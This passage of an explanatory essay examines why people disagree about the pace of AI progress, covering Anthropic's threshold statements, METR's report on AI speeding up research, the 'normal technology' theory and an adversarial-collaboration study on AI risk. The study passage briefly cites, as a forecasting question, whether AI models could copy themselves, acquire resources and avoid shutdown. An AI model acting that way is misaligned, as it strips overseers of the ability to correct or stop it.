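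On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the document accompanying Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 model, dated the day before, said that this model had not met it. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. Accurate headlines could therefore have said either that Anthropic had "crossed the line" or that its newest model had not.

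At least for Anthropic, METR's report contradicts Naam's argument that there was no sign yet of faster progress. It doesn't contradict his point about how autonomous the models were, because it describes a change in the pace of research. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, which could double the pace even if no model could work alone for more than 15 minutes.

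People worry most about whether AI will keep accelerating its own development, and neither of these settles that. The answer depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each generation requires 50% more research than the last. If each generation makes research 20% faster, the next two take 15 and almost 19 months, so progress slows down. If each makes research 80% faster, the next two take 10 and a little over 8 months, so progress speeds up.

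Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved very suddenly. In a later example, thezvi's *AI #196* reported in late November that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems, with a proof in Lean. But a program can check a Lean proof at once, whereas testing an idea about training a large model can take weeks of computing time. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this.

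### Theories and interests

Differences between measures explain most of these cases, but people also choose measures that fit what they already believe about how technology changes the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out one such theory in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the much slower stage in which organisations adopt those products and change how they work. When factories electrified, they gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned their buildings and gave each machine its own motor.

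On this theory, a model can reach 99.9% on a benchmark while software releases rise by only 30%. AI research is the hardest case for the theory, because an AI company adopts its own tools immediately, without waiting for cautious customers or regulators. If AI has really doubled Anthropic's pace, one of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor rely on is weak in the industry where it matters most. They could reply that METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, which is weak evidence about hospitals or law firms.

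In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with members of the *AI 2027* team, who expect far faster change. They agreed that AI would probably soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks but might still regularly fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if a strong form of AGI arrived soon. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore does not show which group is right, because both groups had expected such scores.

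Commercial interest is the most obvious explanation. OpenAI sells Astra, and Huang sells the chips it runs on. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and eleven days later Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the prospectus had already disclosed such a delay as a risk to investors, and that no outsider can verify the dates. Independent testers also depend on the companies. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but OpenAI had to approve METR's post about Sol, and Anthropic controlled what METR could publish about the acceleration.

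Self-interest is a poor predictor of whether a claim will overstate or understate progress, however. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's August report "overall understates" the acceleration. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have had no reason to play down its progress, but a company may prefer to look powerful to customers and harmless to regulators. Self-interest better explains which true figure, such as 99.9%, ends up in a headline.

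Hardly any research directly measures how much each of these causes contributes. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), an experiment in which opponents worked together to find out what would change their minds (an "adversarial collaboration"). The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The typical estimate of that risk was 20% among the worried participants, all experts in the field, and 0.12% among the sceptics, mostly superforecasters.

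The two groups discussed the question at length and came to understand each other's arguments, but neither moved much towards the other. They then looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The researchers found little sign that misunderstanding or different short-term forecasts explained the disagreement. Differences in long-run expectations and general outlook explained it better. For instance, the sceptics thought that extraordinary predictions needed much stronger evidence.

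That study was small and concerned catastrophe, not the meaning of a benchmark score. Arguments about what a machine has already done should be easier to settle. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that many people changed their forecasts after METR's November report, including the AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano. It adds that people often talk past one another because they are forecasting different milestones. But Noahpinion says of the same report that deciding how much of it to believe "requires a lot of guesswork", since the data are not public.
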